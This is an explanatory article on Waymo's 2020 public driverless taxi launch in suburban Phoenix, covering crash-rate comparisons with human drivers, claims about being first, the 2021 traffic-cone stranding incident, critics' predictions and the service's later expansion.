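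By the end of October 2023, Waymo's cars had driven 7.1 million miles without a human driver. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, a company paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for these cars, against 2.78 for human drivers. The difference was too large to attribute to chance.

Waymo released its latest figures in late September 2026, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Through June, its cars had driven 92.1 million driverless miles in Phoenix alone. Waymo reports 0.30 crashes with airbag deployment per million miles there, compared with 1.32 for human drivers, and 0.01 serious-injury crashes, compared with 0.10. Over that distance, those rates amount to about 28 airbag crashes, compared with about 122 for human drivers, and about one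 serious-injury crash, compared with about nine. Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare rates of fatal crashes.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

Waymo calculates its crash rates for human drivers from police reports and official mileage estimates for the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human total. It cannot adjust for the time of day, since the mileage data are annual averages.

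Unreported crashes are the hardest problem. Federal researchers estimate that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises its human injury benchmark to compensate. In Phoenix the corrected benchmark is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.56 is 71 percent lower. Without the correction, on a rough calculation, the benchmark would be about 1.3 and Waymo's rate about 58 percent lower. Teoh and colleagues consider such corrections reasonable, but point out that they depend on the assumption that unreported human crashes resemble the minor incidents self-driving companies have to report. This objection doesn't apply to Waymo's airbag and serious-injury benchmarks, which Waymo doesn't correct.

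Teoh and colleagues used a different method. They read the federal reports on incidents involving self-driving cars from July 2021 through 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. If at least two of the three researchers didn't agree on a report, all three discussed it. They judged 22 percent of the crashes to be reportable or possibly reportable. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, on that basis, driverless Waymos had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. They had 76 percent fewer in Phoenix but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher.

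The researchers acknowledge that their method is subjective, but it reaches a similar result for Phoenix without Waymo's correction. The study still relies on Waymo for the number of miles its cars drove, because no federal rule requires companies to publish this. According to a Quartz summary of a Los Angeles Times report, critics want more independent evaluations because so much of the data comes from Waymo or from studies with its partners.

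TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out that the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. That average is still the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether robotaxis would reduce its crashes, but a crash rate below it does not show that the cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person. Kusano and colleagues agree that a below-average crash rate does not by itself show that the cars met Waymo's own test for approval, the absence of unreasonable risk.

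### Does the later record justify the 2020 decision?

Waymo's cars now crash much less often than human drivers in Phoenix, but Waymo has changed the cars' software and hardware since 2020, and its totals combine all versions. The 74,000 driverless miles before the launch are less than a tenth of one percent of the Phoenix total. Even if those early cars had been in airbag crashes at ten times the human rate, they would have had about one such crash in that distance, and today's overall figure would barely change.

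A risky decision can turn out well, as when someone runs a red light and hits nobody, so the good record after the launch does not prove that the decision was safe. It is still some evidence in favor of Waymo's approval process, because a string of serious crashes would have been strong evidence that the process had failed. Waymo itself uses its crash data to check its methods for approving each release.

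The 47 contacts in the 2020 paper by Schwall and colleagues imply that cars without safety drivers would have between seven and eight per million miles, but Waymo's cars had 20 in their first million driverless miles. Most were minor, and in more than half, a human driver hit a stationary Waymo. By then the cars were also driving in denser places than Chandler, which may explain the whole difference. A fair test would use only the miles from the original suburbs, but Waymo did not break down the contacts by city when it announced the results.

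## How did observers judge the opening, and was it the first of its kind?

Reporters mostly treated the opening as a milestone but had reservations about how long it had taken and where it happened. On a call with journalists the day before, Krafcik described it as "a really, really big deal". Bloomberg News quoted him, and a fuller version of its story in Transport Topics, *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*, called Waymo's pace "plodding". A Washington Post story reprinted by The Nation called the launch "a milestone achievement" for Silicon Valley's self-driving industry. It added that lax regulation and a dry climate had made Arizona a haven for driverless cars, and it recalled the worst accident there, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018. Authorities said the car's safety driver was looking at her phone.

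The service was about two years late. *Here come the robo-taxis* (Axios, October 2018) said that by the end of that year anyone in metro Phoenix would be able to summon a Waymo with an app, within certain areas. The December 2018 launch fell short of that because the cars had safety drivers and only invited customers could ride. When the driverless service opened, Timothy B. Lee wrote in Ars Technica that Waymo was now delivering what it had promised for 2018.

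Before the public launch, a reporter who rode in a driverless minivan in early 2020 found the trip "awe-inspiring", but Axios' *Waymo's driverless milestone marks the start of AV race* (2020) concluded that Waymo had only "crossed the starting line". The company still had to win the public's trust and turn driverless rides into a business, according to the article.

### Four tests of being first

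Whether Waymo was first depends on what counts as a driverless taxi service. Waymo passed four reasonable tests at different times: an empty driver's seat, paying passengers, no secrecy agreement, and sign-up open to anyone.

Waymo had offered both driverless trips and paid rides before October 2020. Early riders had been taking driverless trips since 2019 and perhaps 2018, and Waymo One had charged fares since December 2018, though with a safety driver in front. In its October 2020 announcement, Waymo wrote that its minivans had offered "fully driverless, paid rides" for the past year, which means the first were sold around autumn 2019.

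Waymo's driverless service passed the secrecy test on 8 October itself, because customers could now pay for a ride with nobody at the wheel and tell anyone about it. Waymo One customers had been free to talk about their trips since December 2018, according to Urbanism Next's *Waymo's robotaxi service rolls slowly out in Phoenix*, but only the early riders, who were sworn to secrecy, had ridden without a safety driver.

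Brad Templeton objected in Forbes that the October stage was still invitation-only and that open access came about two months later. The Washington Post had begun its story by saying that anyone in the region could download the app and hail a driverless car, and explained only further down that existing customers came first.

Waymo's statements support Templeton's account of the first day. Krafcik told reporters that "general access to anyone who chooses to download the app" would come only after the company let in new customers a few weeks later. Waymo later added a note above the announcement saying that it had worked through a "long waitlist" and that anyone in the country could now get the app and hail a ride instantly. The note is undated, so it fits Templeton's account of when general access began but would also fit a later date.

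In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2021) argued that the service was not driverless. He accepted that the cars had no human driver inside, but said that a service with remote overseers still had "a human in the loop". He also complained that Waymo would not say whether each overseer watched more than one car. If the ratio was one to one, Waymo had moved the employee out of the car without saving any labor.

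The remote staff could not take over and drive, as the Associated Press had reported at the launch, but Templeton (2020), in *AutoX begins no-safety-driver taxi pilot in Shenzen*, noted that they could act before a car came to a stop and that Waymo monitored its cars more constantly than its Chinese rival AutoX did. By the usual engineering definition, the cars were driverless. Brooks's objection is stronger as a point about cost, since a taxi company gains little from removing the driver if it has to pay someone elsewhere to watch each car.

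### AutoX and Cruise

AutoX, backed by the Chinese technology company Alibaba, was Waymo's closest competitor for being first. On 2 December 2020, it announced rides without safety drivers in Shenzhen, using a fleet of 25 cars. Its passengers were staff and VIP guests, and it did not disclose which roads the cars used. Brooks was unimpressed by a video of an unoccupied AutoX car on empty roads, and wrote that he had never seen an empty road in a Chinese city.

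In late January 2021, AutoX opened a public registration page for rides in Pingshan, a 65-square-mile district of Shenzhen (Crowe, 2021, *AutoX's Shenzhen robotaxi service opens to public*). The company claimed only to be the first in China to offer such rides to the public. Applicants still had to be chosen (Ding, 2021, *Look Ma, No Safety Drivers*). Those chosen could use membership credits for their trips, which may or may not count as paying a fare (Butcher, 2021, *AutoX opens fully driverless RoboTaxi pilot to Chinese public*). AutoX also kept remote operators on standby to suggest a route when a car got stuck, so its service would fail Brooks's test too.

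If Templeton's date is right, Waymo opened its service to everyone less than two months before AutoX began taking applications. That lead is much smaller than it would be if counted from the 2019 date for paid driverless rides.

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was further behind. Headlines in December 2020 said it was testing "fully driverless" cars in San Francisco, but Brooks pointed out that each car had a remote monitor and an employee in the passenger seat who could stop it. By 2022, Cruise was selling driverless rides in the city, but only at night, according to TechPlugged. The service still had a waitlist in mid-2023, when one customer wrote that he and many others could use it only between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., in half of the city. Cruise did operate on San Francisco's harder streets before Waymo opened its service there to everyone. But California suspended Cruise's license in 2023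 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had struck, according to ABC News.

### Passengers with cameras

Because riders were not bound by secrecy agreements, outsiders could watch complete driverless trips, including ones that went badly. The best-known footage came from Joel Johnson, a frequent passenger who posted videos of his rides on YouTube as JJRicks Studios. In May 2021, he filmed a 41-minute trip in Chandler during which the car failed to handle traffic cones.

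The minivan had to turn right onto a four-lane road, but cones closed off the right lane, and it stopped at the stop sign. It asked a remote specialist for help, who gave it the wrong guidance. A Waymo employee told Johnson over the car's audio system that roadside assistance was coming. Then the car made the turn by itself and stopped again, blocking part of the road, while the screen showed one minute until arrival.

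After four minutes, the car backed up and blocked more of the lane. Drivers honked and crossed a double yellow line to get around it. Construction workers removed a cone from its path, but the car stayed put for several minutes, then drove off without warning. The employee on the line asked, "Are we moving?" The BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help* reports that the roadside crew had just arrived, while CNN's *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse* says help was still on its way.

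Further along, the car stopped at more cones. This time a crew reached it, and Johnson warned the worker that the car was "going to escape". It pulled away again as the worker approached, but stopped for good a short distance later. The worker got in and drove Johnson to his destination, about 20 minutes late. Waymo refunded the fare.

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Goes Rogue, Blocking Traffic & Evading Capture* reproduces the statement Waymo gave Johnson for the video. The company admitted that its remote team had provided "incorrect guidance", which made it hard for the car to resume its route. It called the situation "not ideal" but said that the car had driven safely until help arrived and that the company had already improved its procedures. Waymo declined to tell CNN what the guidance had been. Nobody was hurt and the car hit nothing, but Waymo's claim that the car drove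 safely leaves out the drivers who had to enter the oncoming lane to pass it.

Bryant Walker Smith, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of South Carolina, was surprised that nobody had ordered the car to stay put until the crew could board. He saw poor coordination between the car, the remote staff and the crew on the road. Templeton (2021) made a similar criticism in *Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation*. He expected cars to misread cones and remote operators to make mistakes occasionally, but it bothered him that Waymo could not handle the failure gracefully.

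One of the questions Brooks had urged reporters to ask was whether a second car followed each driverless one. Johnson had assumed that a roadside team was always trailing him, but in the video the employee told him that crews waited in a central spot, usually two to five miles away, and that Waymo had never assigned a crew to each car. This saved money, but stranded passengers had to wait for help.

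Johnson himself defended the service. He told CNN that he had taken 146 trips and would keep riding, and he complained on Twitter that people were ignoring his 53 other videos, in which the car "works just fine". He also told the Waymo employee that he had been stranded twice before. Three strandings in 146 trips is about one in every 50, a rate that no early rider could have published. The figure comes from a single passenger, who filmed his rides expecting that something would occasionally go wrong, and it covers delays rather than crashes.

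Waymo still asked some of the preapproved riders to sign non-disclosure agreements when it began its test service in San Francisco in August 2021, according to Human Progress' *Waymo opens up its robotaxis to everyone in San Francisco*. Cones also continued to cause trouble. Johns (2026) reports in *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* that a San Francisco man's Waymo drove through the cones into a work zone on Highway 101 in May 2026 and then sped up. This mistake was more dangerous than the one in Chandler, where the car was mostly too hesitant.

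### A working service or an easy suburb?

Supporters of the Phoenix service could point out that members of the public were paying for rides in cars with no human driver. Skeptics could reply that Waymo had spent a fortune to do this in one of the easiest places in the country. Even Templeton, an admirer, called the area around Chandler "fairly easy". Earlier in 2020, Waymo had raised more than $3 billion, its first money from outside Alphabet. That was about $2 million for each of its 1,500 Waymo One customers, although the money was not only for Phoenix.

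Brooks, the bluntest skeptic, described the settings of such services as "the most benign public suburbs imaginable", where a car could safely make an emergency stop at any time. He thought the companies employed so many people per car that they would lose money even at a thousand times the normal fare. He called these small steps "sensible, and necessary", but objected to headlines that presented them as the arrival of a new form of transport.

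Some of Brooks's evidence was weak. He wrote that Waymo was aiming for just 100 rides a week by the end of 2020, but a Waymo spokeswoman had told The Washington Post that the company expected to exceed its earlier volume of 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week. Brooks may have confused the target with the number of driverless rides before the pandemic, which was between 50 and 200 a week.

In January 2018, he had predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service before 2022, even one with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours. If the October 2020 service counted, he was wrong by more than a year. He excluded it mainly because of the remote staff, but also because Waymo's cars operated in the suburbs rather than in Phoenix itself.

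Paul Christiano's *Self-driving car bets* (2023) also left out the 2020 service, although he had the opposite incentive to Brooks. Christiano, an AI researcher, bet at even odds in 2016 that the public would be able to use self-driving ride services in ten American cities by July 2023. He repeated the bet about a dozen times because almost everyone he spoke to disagreed with him. When he lost, he wrote that the first deployment that might have met the standard was Phoenix in 2022. Counting the suburbs from 2020 would not have won him the bet, since he needed ten cities, so his judgment is a useful check on Brooks's. Like Brooks, he did not regard a service confined to Chandler and its neighbors as a city with driverless taxis.

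Brooks and Christiano drew different lessons from the delay. Brooks thought the companies had been wildly overoptimistic in 2017. Christiano remembered that investors were optimistic enough to bet on the technology, but that most experts and people in tech doubted it would be ready by 2023. He traced the impression of wild optimism to vague headlines, company valuations and Elon Musk. He had himself underestimated the gap between a system that is "pretty good" and one that is "actually good enough". Phoenix is an example of that gap, as Waymo first ran cars there without safety drivers in 2017 but didn't offer such rides to the public until 2020. Christiano expected to see the same gap throughout machine learning. But he doubted that reliability would hold back other kinds of work as much as driving, because a driver has to make a long series of quick decisions without checking them, while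 a software engineer can test code before anyone uses it.

### How fast the service grew

For two years after the opening, the skeptics' view looked right. Waymo did not offer the public driverless rides in downtown Phoenix until November 2022. Wessling (2022), in *Waymo opens autonomous rides to the public in Phoenix*, reports that this was the first public service for the fifth generation of the Waymo Driver, installed in electric Jaguars. The minivans that opened the service in 2020 used the fourth generation, so their success in Chandler did not show that they could have handled a city center. Service to the airport began in December 2022 (Waymo, 2022).

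San Francisco was a harder test, with its hills, fog and dense traffic. Waymo started with selected riders in August 2021, gave driverless rides to its own staff from March 2022, and then admitted people from a waitlist that about 300,000 had joined. In June 2024, it opened the service to anyone, at all hours and across the city (Waymo, 2024). This took just under three years from the first test riders, compared with about three and a half in the Phoenix suburbs, which suggests that what Waymo learned in Phoenix helped it in San Francisco. The San Francisco service also seems to contradict another of Brooks's predictions, that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pickup and drop-off points before 2032.

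Growth then sped up. By May 2024, Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to Fortune (2024). That was at least 250 times its weekly driverless total before the pandemic. In November, Waymo opened the Los Angeles service to everyone (Waymo, 2024), and ABC News reported 150,000 rides a week, three times as many as in May.

Waymo's defenders took this as proof that going slowly had been right. The Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee (2024) wrote that outside investors had pressed the company to move faster, and that its patience had put it ahead of its rivals. Aman Nalavade, a Waymo product manager, told Fortune that "it's bad business to overrun supply". Cruise, a rival that hurried, collapsed, but one failure does not show that Waymo's pace was the best one. Few competitors could have afforded to wait as long as Waymo, which had Alphabet's backing.

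Some of the 2020 limits lasted for years, even in Phoenix. In 2023, a YouTuber raced a Waymo against a Tesla across the enlarged service area. The Tesla took Interstate 10 and covered the 21 miles in about 26 minutes, while the Waymo, which avoided freeways, needed nearly 55. Waymo was still preparing to remove the restriction in November 2025, more than five years after the public launch, when Timothy B. Lee (2025) described the race in *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*.

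Waymo added four cities in Texas and Florida in February 2026 (Muller, *Waymo speeds across America*, 2026). On an undated page about its next launches, Waymo says anyone can download its app and hail a driverless car at any hour in more than ten cities. In July 2023, Christiano guessed that driverless rides would reach ten of the country's 50 largest cities in about two and a half years, around early 2026. Waymo's count may include smaller cities, but he seems to have been roughly right the second time.

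Brooks (2026) was still undecided in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* about whether self-driving cars would succeed in the United States or be abandoned. He named Waymo as the company most likely to determine the outcome, followed by Amazon's Zoox. He would watch how often humans have to intervene. That rate matters for the business as well as the technology, and it could indicate how much of the $16 billion Waymo had just raised from Alphabet and others would go toward paying people to help the cars.
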